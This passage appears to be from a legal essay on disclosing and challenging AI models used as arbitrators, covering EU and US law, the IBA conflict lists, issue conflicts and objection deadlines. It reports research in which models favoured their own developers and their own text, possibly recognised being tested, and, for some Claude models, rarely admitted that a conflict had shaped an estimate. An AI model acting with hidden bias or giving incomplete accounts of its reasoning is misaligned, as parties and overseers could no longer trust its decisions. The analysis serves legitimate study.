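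The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives individuals some rights to be told about automated decisions and to challenge them. It protects people's personal data, so a company in a dispute with another company can't rely on it. Article 22 generally gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include explicit consent and necessity for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Under article 15, the person can find out that such a decision took place and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

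The EU's Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The agency could instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

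That suggestion resembles the swap tests described earlier. A consumer who lost before an AI arbitrator could ask whether the result would have been the same if she had kept the receipt. The answer would often help her more than knowing the model's name, but it would not show whether another version of the model would have ruled for her on the same file.

The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides what the company may withhold.

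The word "solely" in article 22 is difficult to apply. Arbitrus would clearly be covered if it decided a European consumer's claim, because no human has to agree with the result. The AI Arbitrator seems to fall outside the article because it has a human reviewer. But in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right where a lender drew strongly on it to decide whether to grant a loan. A consumer could argue by analogy that a draft award is itself the automated decision if reviewers almost always sign it. The provider's figures on how often reviewers change the winner would then be evidence of whether article 22 applies.

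The EU's revised directive on consumer dispute resolution, adopted in December 2025, will give consumers a more direct right. Member states have until 2028 to put it into national law. A dispute body that uses automated means in its decision-making must inform the parties in advance, and a party can ask for a natural person to review the outcome. The directive does not require the body to identify the model.

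### Guidelines from arbitral institutions

Most institutional guidance is written for human arbitrators who use AI as an aid. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline on AI encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using an AI tool and warns them not to hand over their decision-making to it. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's 2024 guide encourages tribunals to disclose any use of AI to research or interpret the facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. Neither document is binding unless the parties or the tribunal adopt it.

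The most specific advice comes from the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, a nonprofit that promotes arbitration in technology disputes. Under its 2024 guidelines, disclosure is decided case by case. Where disclosure is appropriate, the guidelines suggest giving the tool's name, version and relevant settings, a short description of its use, and the complete prompt with the output. These details are close to what a tester needs, but providing them is optional.

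California's section 1282.1 matches almost word for word a sentence in the same guidelines about AI-generated information outside the record. That may explain why the section fits the AI Arbitrator so poorly. The sentence suits an arbitrator who looks something up with a chatbot, while the AAA's system works mainly on the record and drafts the whole award.

UNCITRAL's Model Law has no provision on AI. In slides dated February 2026, Didia urges UNCITRAL to set out shared principles and to address transparency, consent and accountability without "freezing innovation". Didia also mentions that an AI might one day sit as a formal member of a tribunal. Article 12 of the Model Law would then need new wording, because it requires disclosure from a "person" approached about an appointment. A model can't identify its developer's customers or be held responsible for failing to disclose one, so the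 duty would have to fall on the provider.

Didia raises a fair objection to regulating only arbitrators. Parties already use AI to simulate outcomes, so restricting only the tribunal could leave the parties with better tools than the tribunal has. This is a stronger argument against bans than against disclosure, since an arbitrator who discloses using a model can still use it.

| Rule or guidance | That AI was used | How it works | Model and version |
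|---|---|---|---|
| AAA's AI Led Arbitration Rules | Yes, through the parties' consent | In outline | No |
| California's SB 574, from January 2027 | Only for AI-generated information outside the record | No | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, to individuals | AI's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | Version to regulators; product name in a public database |
| GDPR | Yes, if the decision is solely automated | Yes, as applied to the person's data | No |
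| Revised EU consumer directive | Yes, in advance | No | No |
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators | Encourages consultation | No | No |
| Stockholm Chamber of Commerce | Encourages disclosure | No | No |
| Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center | Case by case | Suggests describing the use and giving the prompt | Suggests name, version and settings |

### Asking for the version anyway

A party can still ask for information that no rule entitles it to, and it has the most leverage before it consents. In an AI Arbitrator case, a claimant should ask before paying the $2,500, because the AAA refunds it only if the respondent refuses the service. The respondent has ten business days after the filing to ask and decide. If either side makes its consent conditional on a written answer, the AAA must either name the model or handle the case under its ordinary procedures.

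A party should ask which dated model version writes the issue analysis, which one writes the draft award, and whether the AAA will tell both sides if either changes before the arbitrator signs. If the party only asks "Do you use OpenAI?", a yes could refer to a dozen different models.

If all the arbitrators are human, the parties can ask at the start for a procedural order requiring them to name any AI tool they use on the merits and its version. The Silicon Valley list would serve as a template. In Europe, an individual who suspects a machine decided the case can send the provider a request under article 15 of the GDPR. The provider normally has one month to respond, and it can't refuse simply by calling everything a trade secret.

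## Which facts about a model justify a challenge

Most of what a party learns from a model's version, developer and test results will not justify a challenge. Under the Model Law, a challenge needs justifiable doubts about impartiality or independence, and five facts about a model could raise them. They are listed roughly from the strongest ground to the weakest, partly because the later ones are harder to prove. For example, anyone can look up a shareholding, but a party would need an experiment to show that the model's verdicts are biased toward one side.

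### The developer is a party or has a stake in one

Suppose a contractor brings a claim against OpenAI over an unpaid data centre invoice, and the arbitration service runs on an OpenAI model. The International Bar Association bars a party's employees and managers from serving as arbitrators, even if both parties consent. The same rule should apply to a model that one of the parties built.

Some models go easy on the company that trained them, even though they lack an employee's usual motive for bias, a salary to lose. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unfavourable news stories about those companies. They measured how much more kindly the models treated their own developer than the others, on a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total favouritism). xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04,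 while Alibaba's, Meta's and Google's showed no clear favouritism. At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least, which may be progress or may mean that newer models are better at recognizing a test.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected their estimate. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of the companies.

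A model's loyalty to its developer may depend partly on its configuration. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred the company tied to whatever identity the experimenters assigned them. Models told that they were a fictional system called Kingo strongly preferred its fictional maker. A provider might reduce this bias by leaving the developer's name out of the instructions, although the model may also have learned from its training who made it.

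None of these experiments involved a legal dispute, and some of the effects were small. These limits hardly matter for this ground, because a party that objects to its opponent's employee as arbitrator doesn't have to prove that the employee would have favored its employer.

Financial ties differ in how strongly they support a challenge. Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic, which makes Claude, so a customer with a claim against Amazon would have good reason to object to Claude deciding it. The International Bar Association puts an arbitrator whose employer has a significant commercial relationship with a party on its waivable red list, so the arbitrator can still serve if both sides expressly agree. An ordinary business subscription is a far weaker ground for challenge, because if it counted, hardly any model could decide a case against a large company.

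The date of a business tie matters more for a model than for a human arbitrator. A human arbitrator may start to favour a new client at once, but a company that became the developer's customer last month can't have influenced a version released last year. Such a tie usually doesn't justify removing the model, but it is a reason to keep the version fixed until the case ends.

### A party chose, configured or trained the model

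When a company chooses the only decision-maker for all its customers, the customers don't have an equal say in the choice. That alone proves little, because somebody has to choose and the company may have compared only prices.

Writing the model's instructions is more serious. If a cryptocurrency exchange adds a line telling the model to count missing records against the claimant, it has privately told the tribunal how to decide. The closest human counterpart is an arbitrator who has advised a party on the dispute or had an earlier involvement in it, a conflict the International Bar Association also puts on its waivable red list. Using a model that one side configured should likewise require the other side's informed and express consent. The exchange could instead put its rule about missing records in the contract, where customers can read it and a court can refuse to enforce it if it is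 unfair.

The strength of an objection to training material depends on who supplied the material. If an insurer supplied 5,000 of its own claim decisions, the model has learned to decide as the insurer would, and a claimant should be able to remove the model without having to test it.

Material from a neutral institution is harder to challenge. *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025) gives the views of a dozen practitioners on the AAA's system. One of them, the lawyer Daniel Guadalupe, asks whether its awards will favour one side because older awards did, perhaps owners over contractors in home improvement disputes. Guadalupe also notes that consumer fraud statutes are common in that field, which suggests an innocent explanation, since owners should win more often if the law protects them.

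Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025), in *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, doubt that the narrow grounds for overturning an award cover how a model was trained. A high win rate for owners in the past awards used to train a model should not be enough to remove it, but it is a good reason to demand that the model be tested on similar disputes.

An objection to a model's training data is stronger if the opponent appears often in it. Two of the practitioners in Er and colleagues' collection put the AAA's training set at about 1,400 cases from a recent two-year period. A builder involved in 70 of those cases would appear in 5% of the set.

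### The same model wrote the contract or one side's submissions

Law firms and arbitration services use many of the same models, so one side will often have used the model that decides the dispute. A human arbitrator who had advised one side on the dispute would fall under the waivable red list, but the comparison is loose because a model normally carries nothing over from one customer's session to another's. If a provider did store one side's confidential drafts where the AI decision-maker could access them, that alone should be enough for the challenge to succeed. Otherwise, the concern is that the model may favour text it wrote itself.

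In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 human résumés and then choose between versions. The models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, with a bias of 67% to 82% for the major models. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. When models compared their own résumés with those written by other models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference.

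*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) distinguishes a model's preference for AI writing over human writing from a preference for its own writing. It reanalyses 21,828 choices from an earlier experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. After adjusting for how much all five models liked each model's writing, a model favoured its own text by only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment would almost certainly have detected a five-point preference. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the question is relevant to that business.

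*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four families of open models favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, after allowing for differences in quality. A much bigger problem was that reversing the order of two answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, select story ingredients from a fixed list and then grade each other's selections. The models wrote no prose, so style could not reveal who had made a selection. Without labels, the models' preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers had allowed for quality and for how strictly each model graded. With labels, a model scored a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was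 labelled as the model's own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made it. An arbitration service should therefore remove any sign of which AI tool a party used.

This evidence makes a shared drafting tool a weak ground for a challenge. The ground would also be easy to abuse, since a party could remove any model it disliked by having that model polish its brief. A consumer who writes a complaint by hand and faces a company with AI-written submissions may be at a real disadvantage, but replacing the model with one that has the same stylistic bias won't remove it. Converting both sides' submissions to one plain format might help. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting two answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half.

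### The verdict changes with the party's identity

If a human arbitrator admitted that a foreign company would have won under a local name, nobody would defend the award. Proof of the same bias in a model should be just as damaging, and it is a much better ground for challenge than a shared drafting tool. This bias comes later in the order because an outsider can't detect it without a swap test.

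*LLMs on Trial* (2025) shows how to prepare such a test from real judgments by changing only the sentences that mention a characteristic of a party. It also distinguishes bias from unequal accuracy, because a model can treat men and women differently while making errors of the same size for both.

The reasons in an award are unlikely to reveal demographic bias. Betley and colleagues cite a hiring experiment in which models favoured women and Black candidates without mentioning it in their reasoning. In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, however, GPT-4o's verdicts followed the precedent whether the defendant was Horvat, a sympathetic Croat, or Vuković, an unsympathetic Serb. Such bias varies by model and task, so a party can't assume it is present.

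Swapping one characteristic of a party for another sometimes changes the correct answer. Nationality can determine whether a treaty protects an investor, and many laws give a consumer rights that a business doesn't have. A model that decides differently after such a swap may simply be applying the law.

If the swapped characteristic is legally irrelevant, even a small effect should count as grounds for a challenge, provided it clearly exceeds the variation from repeated runs and harmless edits. Nobody has a legitimate interest in a slight prejudice against foreigners. The size of the effect matters more in deciding whether hiding the parties' names would solve the problem.

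### How the law treats a human's legal views

The hardest ground is an issue conflict, where the decision-maker already has a settled view on a question that the case depends on. Human law is tolerant of this. The International Bar Association's green list, which covers situations that arbitrators don't have to disclose, includes having expressed a general legal opinion, for example in a law review article, on an issue that also arises in the arbitration. Having publicly advocated a position on the case itself is on its orange list, and the arbitrator must disclose it.

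The classic defence of this tolerance dates from 1972, when Justice William Rehnquist of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to disqualify himself from *Laird v. Tatum*, a challenge to government surveillance of civilians. Before joining the court, he had worked at the Justice Department and publicly defended the legality of such surveillance. The losing side asked him to step aside after the court had ruled for the government by five votes to four, with Rehnquist in the majority.

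Rehnquist's memorandum relied partly on history. Hugo Black had helped write the Fair Labor Standards Act as a senator and later sat in the case that upheld it. Felix Frankfurter had attacked labour injunctions in a book, helped draft the statute restricting them, and then wrote the court's opinion in a leading case on that statute. Rehnquist argued that a justice whose mind was a blank slate on the constitution would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias". All judges have views, and whether they have stated them in public is largely chance.

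The memorandum also gave a practical reason not to withdraw. The Supreme Court has no substitute justices, so a withdrawal can leave it evenly divided and the law unsettled. In a footnote, Rehnquist sharply distinguished views expressed before a nomination from views expressed by a nominee, because a nominee who announces how they would decide a question appears to be offering a vote in return for the job.

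Critics attacked the decision, and Oregon State University's *Actors in the Judicial Process* describes it as part of the reason Congress rewrote the recusal law in 1974. The new law disqualifies a judge who, as a government lawyer, expressed an opinion on the merits of the particular case, but not a judge who only holds a general view of the law. This distinction is similar to the one between the orange and green lists.

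In *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002), the Supreme Court gave the most useful analysis of what impartiality means. Minnesota had forbidden candidates in judicial elections to announce their views on disputed legal issues, and the court held that this violated free speech. Justice Scalia's majority opinion distinguished three meanings of impartiality:

- **No bias between the parties.** The judge applies the law to one party in the same way as to any other. Scalia treated this as the traditional meaning.
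- **No preconception about the law.** Scalia thought it almost impossible to find a judge without any, and undesirable to try.
- **Open-mindedness.** The judge may have a view but remains willing to consider opposing arguments. Scalia accepted that this might be desirable but did not believe that Minnesota had adopted its rule to protect it.

Scalia conceded that a party arguing against a judge's known view will probably lose. But anyone else who took the same position would be just as likely to lose, so the judge is not biased against that party.

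Investment arbitrators have had to decide how far this tolerance extends, because the same treaty questions recur and a small group of people decides many of the cases. In *Urbaser v. Argentina*, two Spanish investors in a water concession objected to Campbell McLachlan, a professor whom Argentina had appointed. McLachlan had published firm opinions on two questions that the investors considered crucial, one of which was when an economic crisis can excuse a state from its obligations. In 2010 the other two arbitrators rejected the challenge, holding that an academic opinion alone was not enough to disqualify him. The opinion had to be so specific and clear that a reasonable observer would expect McLachlan to rely on it without properly considering the parties' facts and arguments.

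A challenge did succeed in *CC/Devas v. India* in 2013. Francisco Orrego Vicuña had sat on three tribunals that took the same view of a state's "essential security interests", and had defended that view in print after reviewing committees criticized it. Judge Peter Tomka, who ruled on the challenge, concluded that an observer could reasonably doubt whether Orrego Vicuña would approach the question with an open mind. Marc Lalonde, who had joined two of the same awards but had not defended them afterwards, stayed on the tribunal. The two cases also applied different tests, since the ICSID rules in *Urbaser* require a manifest lack of the qualities an arbitrator needs, while the UNCITRAL rules in *Devas* require only justifiable doubts.

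### A model that reads the burden of proof strictly

In the Lemon experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 held claimants strictly to the documents they had submitted, and the exchange won more often than it did under Opus 4.7. Scalia's distinctions help identify what might be wrong with that.

Opus 4.8 may well be unbiased between the parties. It treats them alike if it would apply the same standard with Lemon as the claimant, but the experiment could not establish that it would. The model clearly has a preconception about the law, as every judge does.

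Open-mindedness is easier to test in a model than in a person. The tester can run the case again with the strongest authority for the other view added to the file, such as a statute that requires a card issuer to prove that the customer authorized a payment. If the verdict changes, the strict reading was only a default that a good argument could overcome. If the model still rules for the exchange despite a binding rule, it has failed to consider a decisive argument, and the customer has a stronger case for a challenge than the investors in *Urbaser* had.

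Repetition alone doesn't show a closed mind. A model may have applied the same view of the burden of proof in 10,000 cases, far more than Orrego Vicuña's three cases, but it would do that even if the view were correct.

There is a strong case for treating strictness as an ordinary legal view. Claimants normally have to prove their claims, and when evidence is missing, somebody has to lose. Any replacement model will also have some default for such cases. If a consumer could remove Opus 4.8 for being strict, Lemon could remove Opus 4.7 for being lenient, and the two sides could go on objecting until no model was left. In Posner and Saran's terms, a formalist judge follows the rules even when the result is unattractive, and a realist judge departs from them for reasons of policy or morality. Courts employ both kinds of judge, and a litigant assigned a formalist has no right to a realist instead.

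Gandall and colleagues suggest that giving one side an advance ruling might not count as partiality, since the legal logic behind the ruling exists no matter who asks for it. The same argument could cover a strict model, which would apply its logic to any claimant.

Scalia's point that any other party would fare the same assumes that the parties on each side of a legal issue vary. But in consumer arbitration, the company knows in advance which side it will be on. If customers bring every claim and the company defends every one, a model whose legal views are hard on claimants will in practice be hard on customers, even if it doesn't recognize the company's name.

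Scale makes this worse because a single model gives every customer the same reading, whereas a strict human arbitrator hears a limited number of cases and customers who draw someone else may do better. If the nine-point shift between the two versions of Claude held across 10,000 claims of $500 each, moving to the newer version would turn 900 customer wins into losses, worth $450,000. Wolters Kluwer warns that a company that knows this has every incentive to name the favourable model in its contracts, and that it makes this choice once, out of sight, long before any dispute.

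Rehnquist's practical argument also supports allowing challenges to models, because a provider can replace a model in minutes, whereas the Supreme Court could not replace a justice. Anyone with enough case files can also measure a model's outlook, rather than learning of it only by chance. The footnote about nominees comes closest to the real problem. A judge may have a view on the burden of proof, but one party should not have given the judge the job because of it.

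A model's strict reading should not justify a challenge by itself, but one side's decision to choose the model for that strictness can. The drawback is that a customer who gets a strict model by chance loses the same $60 as one whose opponent chose it deliberately. But an institution can correct the strictness for everyone by writing the proper burden of proof into its instructions. It can't expect a company that benefits from the strictness to do the same.

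Evidence of selection would be especially strong if a bank used a model that is strict with claimants to decide customer complaints, and one that is lenient with claimants to decide its own debt claims. The bank would gain from both models, and no theory of law would explain the choice, because the two apply the burden of proof in opposite ways.

### A test for challenges based on a lean

Four questions can separate a legal outlook from partiality.

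**Does the model's lean depend on who the party is or on the legal question?** A swap test checks this by changing a party's name or nationality where it is irrelevant to the case. If the verdicts change, the challenge should succeed without considering the other three questions. If the lean depends on the legal question, the challenger needs to show more.

To justify a challenge, a model's difference from human arbitrators should be large. If its outlook falls within the normal range for experienced arbitrators, a party could have faced the same outlook in a human. As a working rule, an institution might require a gap of at least five percentage points from the human average, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. The exact threshold is a matter of judgment, but a five-point gap would affect many people in a large caseload.

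**Did one side choose the model for its bias?** Direct proof will be rare because the company that chose the model holds the evidence. The company should therefore have to disclose any comparison of models it ran or bought before choosing, and its reasons for the choice. If it refuses, the person ruling on the challenge can infer that it knew about the bias.

**Could the other side have known?** The International Bar Association's guidelines treat a party as knowing whatever a reasonable enquiry would have revealed. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Given the green light the IBA modernises guidelines on conflicts of interest* observes that this shifts some of the burden of investigation to the parties. That is fair to a company with lawyers and access to published test results, but a customer disputing a $60 card charge can't reasonably be expected to run 155 case files through two models. Knowledge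 should also count against a party only if the party could have acted on it, and a customer with a take-it-or-leave-it contract could not.

| Situation | Tied to | Large? | Selected by one side? | Could the other side have known? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exchange tests ten models and names the strictest in its customer terms | Legal question | Yes | Yes | No | Succeeds |
| An institution draws the same model at random from a published list | Legal question | Yes | No | Yes | Fails |
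| Two companies read a model's test results and agree to use it | Legal question | Yes | No, both chose it | Yes | Fails |
| A model rules for a supplier more often when the supplier has a local name | Identity | Any clear effect | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Succeeds |

The most difficult case is a company that picked a model because it was cheap and learned only later that the model leans in the company's favor. A challenge to the model's early awards for biased selection should fail, because the company did not choose the model for its lean. But if the company keeps the model for next year's claims after seeing the results, that is also a choice, and customers should be able to challenge it.

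## Who may object, and by when

A customer with a good reason to challenge a model can still be unable to do so. The rules may give somebody else the right to object, or the deadline may pass before the customer learns of the reason. Wolters Kluwer's article on the Lemon experiment asks who should have standing (the right to bring a challenge) but leaves the question open.

### The two parties

Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, either party can challenge an arbitrator, and there is little reason to change that when the arbitrator is an AI. A company in a dispute with a customer might discover halfway through the case that the customer's law firm owns shares in the AI's developer. If only customers could object, the company could not challenge the AI despite this conflict of interest.

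The party that chose the model should face a tighter limit on its objections. Article 12 already lets a party that took part in an appointment object only for reasons it learned of afterwards. For a model, that party should be treated as knowing the results of every test it ran or bought. Otherwise it could name a model, read an unfavourable summary of the case and then object to a weakness it already knew about.

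Under section 1034 of the *German Arbitration Act* (1998), a party can also ask a court to appoint the arbitrator if the arbitration agreement puts it at a disadvantage by giving the other side "preponderant rights" over the composition of the tribunal. Chambers' *International Arbitration 2025* (2025) gives the example of a clause that lets one party alone nominate the sole arbitrator. The disadvantaged party has to prove only that the clause gave its opponent too much control, not that the arbitrator is biased. A company that names one AI model as the decision-maker in a million customer contracts has that kind of control over the tribunal.

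The German rule fits less well if the company picks only the provider and the provider picks the model. The company can then deny having chosen a decision-maker, even if it chose that provider because of the model. Rules for AI could close this gap by treating the choice of a provider that offers only one model as a choice of that model.

### Organizations, regulators and later claimants

A consumer organization could pay for one test of a model and use the result for every customer. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms is a good pattern to follow. Article 7 requires member states to have effective ways to stop companies from using unfair terms. These must allow consumer organizations to challenge standard terms in court without waiting for a customer to have a dispute.

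A union can help when an arbitrator is being chosen because it has arbitrators' records, which an individual worker with a single claim lacks. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, contrast consumer cases with arbitration between unions and employers, where both sides know the arbitrators' records and each eliminates arbitrators known to favour the other.

An organization may care most about setting a precedent, while a customer it represents may prefer a quick decision from a strict model to a six-month wait for a lenient one. The organization should therefore be able to challenge a company's use of a model in general, but not to intervene in an individual's case without that person's consent. In the United States, *Concepcion* lets companies rule out class actions in their arbitration clauses, so an organization would probably need the provider's rules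 to give it the right to bring a general challenge.

A regulator has investigators and can demand documents, including the company's comparison of models, but it is slow and subject to politics. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule restricting arbitration clauses in some financial contracts, and Congress repealed it within months. Letting a regulator remove the decision-maker from a live case would also be dangerous where the state is a party or wants a particular result. Regulators are better suited to controlling the list of models before any case begins. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, does something similar with human arbitrators. It draws up a random list of them for each case, and an accounting firm has verified the method.

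People whose later cases the same model will decide also have a real interest, since the model will apply the burden of proof in the same way to their disputes. But nobody knows yet who they are, they haven't agreed to arbitrate the present case, and the case is usually confidential. Courts sometimes hear outsiders, as the UK Supreme Court heard the grain traders' association in the Halliburton case, but those outsiders gave information and did not control the challenge. Later claimants can reasonably wait and object in their own cases, provided the test results are public by then.

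### The human reviewer and the developer

A reviewer who has read 200 drafts may notice that the model counts every missing record against the customer. No party to a single case could see this pattern. At the American Arbitration Association, the reviewer could spot it in the AI's issue analysis or draft award.

Even so, the reviewer shouldn't have a right to remove the model. Someone who objects after reading a draft reveals who they think should win, and the losing side would suspect that the objection was about the result. Under the Model Law's default procedure, the tribunal rules on a challenge first, so a reviewer might rule on their own objection. The reviewer can also rewrite the draft instead. A duty to report the pattern to the provider and both parties would be better, because they can act on the information. The provider pays the reviewer, so the rules should also protect a reviewer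 who reports.

The developer's position is closer to that of the challenged arbitrator. The Arbitration Rules of UNCITRAL (2021) require a party challenging an arbitrator to notify that arbitrator as well as the other parties. California gives a judge challenged for cause ten days to answer and treats silence as consent to disqualification. In an employment case, a trial judge struck out a challenge on the seventh day, but the California Court of Appeal (2023) reinstated it and gave the judge the remaining three days to respond.

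A developer may hold facts that nobody else has, such as the date of an unannounced update. But it also has a commercial reason to defend its product at length, with better lawyers than a consumer can afford. It would also learn about a confidential dispute by taking part in the hearing. The simplest compromise is to let the developer answer written questions about the model within ten days, without learning the parties' names. It should have no right to argue the merits or to appeal. Its failure to answer shouldn't decide the matter, because a large developer may not care about a $60 claim. The provider chose to use the model and should have to defend it.

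### A company names a favourable model in its contract

Suppose an exchange tests several models, finds that one rarely rules for customers, and names that model in its standard terms. A customer accepts the terms with a tap on her phone. Two years later she disputes a charge and learns about the tests from a journalist's article.

She has consented in the formal sense, since the clause named the model. But she couldn't tell from the name how the model treats missing evidence, and she couldn't have changed the clause even if she had known. Section 1031 of the *German Arbitration Act* requires a consumer's arbitration agreement to be in a personally signed document that contains nothing else, unless a notary certifies it. That would help by making her notice the clause, but it would not show her which way the model leans when evidence is missing.

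Under the EU directive, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those whose "object or effect" is to hinder legal remedies by shifting to the consumer a burden of proof that the law puts on the other party. If the law requires the exchange to prove that a customer authorized a payment, but the exchange knowingly names a model that makes customers prove they did not, the clause comes very close to this example.

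A customer may also be able to object after arguing her case. In the European Court of Justice's *Elisa María Mostaza Claro v Centro Móvil Milenium SL* (2006), a Spanish phone customer had left her contract before the minimum period ended. The arbitration body gave her ten days to refuse arbitration and go to court instead. She didn't refuse, argued the merits and lost, and only then claimed that the arbitration clause was unfair. The phone company and the German government warned that allowing such late objections would seriously undermine awards. The court held that a judge asked to annul the award must still examine the clause and annul the award if the clause is unfair. It reasoned that consumers may not know their rights, or may be put off by the cost of enforcing them.

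In the later *Asturcom* case, the customer neither took part in the arbitration nor tried to annul the award, which ordered her to pay €669.60 (facts from the legal blog Conflict of Laws). The same court held that a judge asked to enforce the award must examine whether the arbitration clause was fair wherever national law would allow it in a similar domestic case. Spanish statute goes further, according to the Spanish law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026), because a clause sending a consumer to ordinary arbitration does not bind the consumer if it was signed before the dispute arose. At least one English case, *Mylcrist Builders v Buck*, reached a similar result. The judge refused to enforce an award against a homeowner because the builder's standard arbitration clause was unfair to her (New Law Journal).

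American law favors the company more, because the customer would have to show that the clause was unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair both in its terms and in how the company obtained her agreement to it. She has a useful precedent in *Graham v. Scissor-Tail* (1981), where a standard music contract made the musicians' own union the arbitrator of disputes with a concert promoter. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the choice of arbitrator but kept the agreement to arbitrate, so that the parties could find someone neutral.

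California also limits what people can sign away in advance. *Roussos v. Roussos* (California Court of Appeal, 2021) concerned two brothers who ran a group of property companies. In 2012 they agreed "not to contest" that a retired judge, John Shook, would arbitrate all issues between them. When a new dispute reached him in 2018, Shook disclosed that he had handled two earlier arbitrations involving the family. One brother, Ted, already knew this, but he served a notice of disqualification nine days later. Shook stayed on and decided for the other brother.

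The court ordered the award vacated because state law lets a party disqualify a proposed arbitrator on the basis of a required disclosure, and the brothers could not contract out of that protection. The judges worried that circumstances could change between the agreement and the dispute. Shook, for example, could have accepted repeated work from one side's lawyers. A model named in 2024 may likewise have a new version by 2026. But the statute refers to a "person" who will serve as arbitrator, so it is unclear whether it covers a model. The case for protecting a phone customer is stronger than it was for the brothers, who had roughly equal bargaining power.

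The remedy for a successful objection matters as much as the right to object. If the whole arbitration clause is void, the customer has to go to court, where the fees may exceed a $60 claim. The German rule replaces only the decision-maker. A provider's rules should let the customer choose between a neutral decision-maker at no extra charge and taking the claim to a small claims court.

The exchange can object that she should not get two chances by waiting to see who wins. That objection is fair if, after the dispute arose, the exchange told her plainly how the model had performed and that she could refuse it for free. She should be bound if she then goes ahead, but not if she only accepted the original terms.

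### Time limits for human arbitrators

Time limits exist to stop this kind of gamble. The Model Law gives a party 15 days to bring a challenge after learning of the grounds for it, and the German act allows two weeks. Under article 4 of the Model Law, a party who "knows" of a breach of procedure and carries on without objecting loses the right to object.

California's system is stricter. Appell (2026) explains in *Disqualification of a neutral arbitrator on statutory and judicial grounds* that a party normally has 15 days to object after the arbitrator's disclosure. If the disclosure omitted something material, the party can object later, but generally not after the arbitrator has ruled on any contested matter. However, a party can raise serious grounds that would also disqualify a judge, such as a financial interest, until the arbitration ends.

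Watt and Burns (2022), in *Disqualifying arbitrators under the California Arbitration Act*, describe a case in which a bank objected too late under these limits. A customer had accused the bank of failing to prevent the theft of his disability benefits, and the arbitrator made an interim award in his favour. While opposing his claim for legal fees, the bank discovered that the arbitrator had left something out of the disclosure. It did not object until it had lost on the fees as well, when it asked a court to throw out the award. The appeal court held that the bank should have objected within 15 days of discovering the omission.

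That result is sensible for a bank that had lawyers and knew a specific fact on a specific day. Most people whose disputes an AI model decides have neither a lawyer nor that kind of knowledge.

### How the limits misfire

In the invented Reyes case, Harbour Disputes sent its notice on 2 November, and Dana Reyes has until 17 November to object to Tern 3.2. If the developer replaces it with Tern 3.3 on 20 November without telling anyone, and the award arrives on 10 December, she will have missed the deadline for a version that did not decide her case. Under the Model Law, a new 15 days would start when she learned of the change, but the case would probably be over by then. Under the International Bar Association's reasonable-enquiry standard, Harbour might even argue that she should have asked.

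A party who goes ahead after receiving an incomplete notice can also lose the right to object. In *Dornbirer v. Kaiser*, which the California Court of Appeal discusses in *Roussos*, an arbitrator disclosed many earlier cases involving the health insurer Kaiser but left out dates, lawyers' names and details of the awards. The claimant could see that these were missing, went ahead anyway and lost the right to object. By that logic, a customer who receives a notice without the AI's version number and goes ahead has waived the objection, even if she doesn't know that the number matters.

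A disposition causes the most trouble because it doesn't become known on any particular day. If an institution makes 40 awards a month with a new version of a model, it needs nearly ten months to collect the 388 awards that would reliably show a 10-point rise in the company's win rate. Most of those customers will have received their awards before anyone could have proved the rise. The company may have known about it from the start if it tested the model privately.

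A better rule would start the 15 days only when a party receives a notice identifying the exact version of the AI and giving its test results. The 15 days would restart if the provider changed the version or its instructions, or obtained a new result suggesting that the AI favors one side. California arbitrators already have ten days to report anything new they become aware of, according to Appell, and providers could follow the same timetable. But a provider that has to report only what it knows has a reason not to test, so it should have to test each version before using it.

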